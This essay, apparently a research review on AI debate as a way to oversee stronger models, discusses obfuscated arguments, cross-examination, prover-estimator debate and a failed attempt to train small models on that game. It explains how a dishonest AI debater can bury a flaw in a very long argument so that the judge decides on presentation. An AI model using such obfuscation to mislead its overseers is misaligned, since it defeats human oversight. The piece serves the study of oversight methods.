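A judge who distrusts long arguments that depend on every step would also distrust some honest ones. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano ran, honest arguments also grew to dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent could say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that it couldn't tell where. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say that it is probably sound and the other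 say that it probably isn't. As far as the researchers could tell, a dishonest debater could create this situation for every physics question they had been studying.

An honest expert may have good reason to distrust such an argument, perhaps because years of solving similar problems make its structure look odd. But the expert may be unable to turn that reason into steps that a layperson can check. The judge then has little to go on except how the debaters sound, much as in a debate about a hidden coin. A dishonest debater can thus use a very long argument to make presentation matter again in a debate that was supposed to be decided on content.

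The discovery greatly weakened the case for cross-examination. Questioning an earlier copy of a debater exposes the debater if it changes its position to suit the attack, but an obfuscated argument doesn't require it to change position. The copy can commit to all 1,024 steps and answer every question consistently, because it doesn't know which step is false either.

The theoretical result also became narrower. The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic limits, a judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the ones with an argument short enough for a debater to write out in full and for somebody to check. One commenter suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments at the start and then quote from each other's text. The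 reply was that a practical debate would probably run much like this, but that it gives up on the very large arguments debate was meant to handle.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a game in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true. The prover then chooses one of the smaller claims for the next round, and does best by picking one where the estimate is badly wrong.

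Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten steps, one of which is wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each step a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a true step, the estimate is only 10 points too low, so the prover gains little by attacking that estimate. If the prover hides the flaw again among ten smaller steps, the estimates in that round are off by about one point. In general, with *q* steps per round, the error is about 1/*q* in the first round and at most 1/*q*² in the second. Because the estimator's doubt is calibrated, a prover can't exploit it without knowing where the flaw is.

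An honest prover faces the same scepticism, since the estimator can also assign 90% to each of ten true steps. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments, where a little doubt about the steps doesn't overturn the conclusion. An honest prover can't win with a true claim that has only fragile arguments. The honest physics arguments might well have failed this test, because their steps needed 99% confidence.

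In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train models to play this game. They used small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages. They trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the truth, and used reinforcement learning to train the prover to show where the estimates were wrong. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the final small claims were true.

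Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and its errors varied widely from one round of training to the next. The prover's average reward was mostly negative or near zero. In one sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator answered close to 50% each time, even though it could read the passage.

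Guan and Hou interpret this as a mismatch between incentives and training. Honesty may be the best strategy in theory when both players play optimally, but training won't necessarily get them there. This general point seems right, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) likewise argues that research on supervising stronger models should focus on learning. But the experiment is weak evidence about this protocol. The abstract describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, whereas in the results the prover hardly changed, with a standard measure of its distance from the original model staying almost flat.

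That isn't very surprising, because a penalty discouraged the prover from moving far, and it updated only once every five iterations, or about 20 times in a run of 100. Models needed far more training steps than that to exploit even the simple cues that Wang and colleagues planted. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 120 iterations took Guan and Hou four days, so longer runs were probably impractical.

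Guan and Hou also kept the debates shallow and didn't measure obfuscation, so the prover never had a real chance to hide a flaw among hundreds of steps. The experiment shows that small models struggle to learn the game. It is still unknown whether the protocol would stop a capable prover from obfuscating. They suggest first training the estimator separately until its probabilities are reliable, and testing obfuscation only after both players can learn.

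### Cross-examination remains untested in training

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that trains debaters under cross-examination, which means asking an earlier copy of a debater what it meant. The evidence for cross-examination comes from mathematical results and from debates between people, who had to imitate the copying. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds a mathematical model in which one side claims that a program will probably output 1, and the other side watches the computation bit by bit and can stop it at any point to dispute the claim. This is quite different from questioning a copy about its wording.

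Copying a debater is easy with language models, because a researcher only has to give the same model the transcript up to an earlier point and ask it the question. An experiment could train two groups of debaters against the same judge on questions with known answers, using cross-examination in only one group. It could then compare the judge's accuracy with each group and how often the debaters in each contradict themselves.

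Testing the method on untrained debaters would take fewer resources but might be misleading. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, in the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the critic's first speech gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time as judges who also saw the rebuttals. They warn that later speeches might still matter in training. The same could be true of cross-examination, which is mainly meant to make a debater commit to its answers in advance. An untrained debater has never lost a debate over an inconsistent answer, so it has had no reason to learn how to handle cross-examination.

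Training might teach copies of a debater to stick to one meaning for each term or, if specific answers keep losing debates, to give vague ones. The opponent can quote a vague answer against the debater, but the judge then has to decide whether "it depends what you mean" is an evasion or an honest answer to an unclear question.
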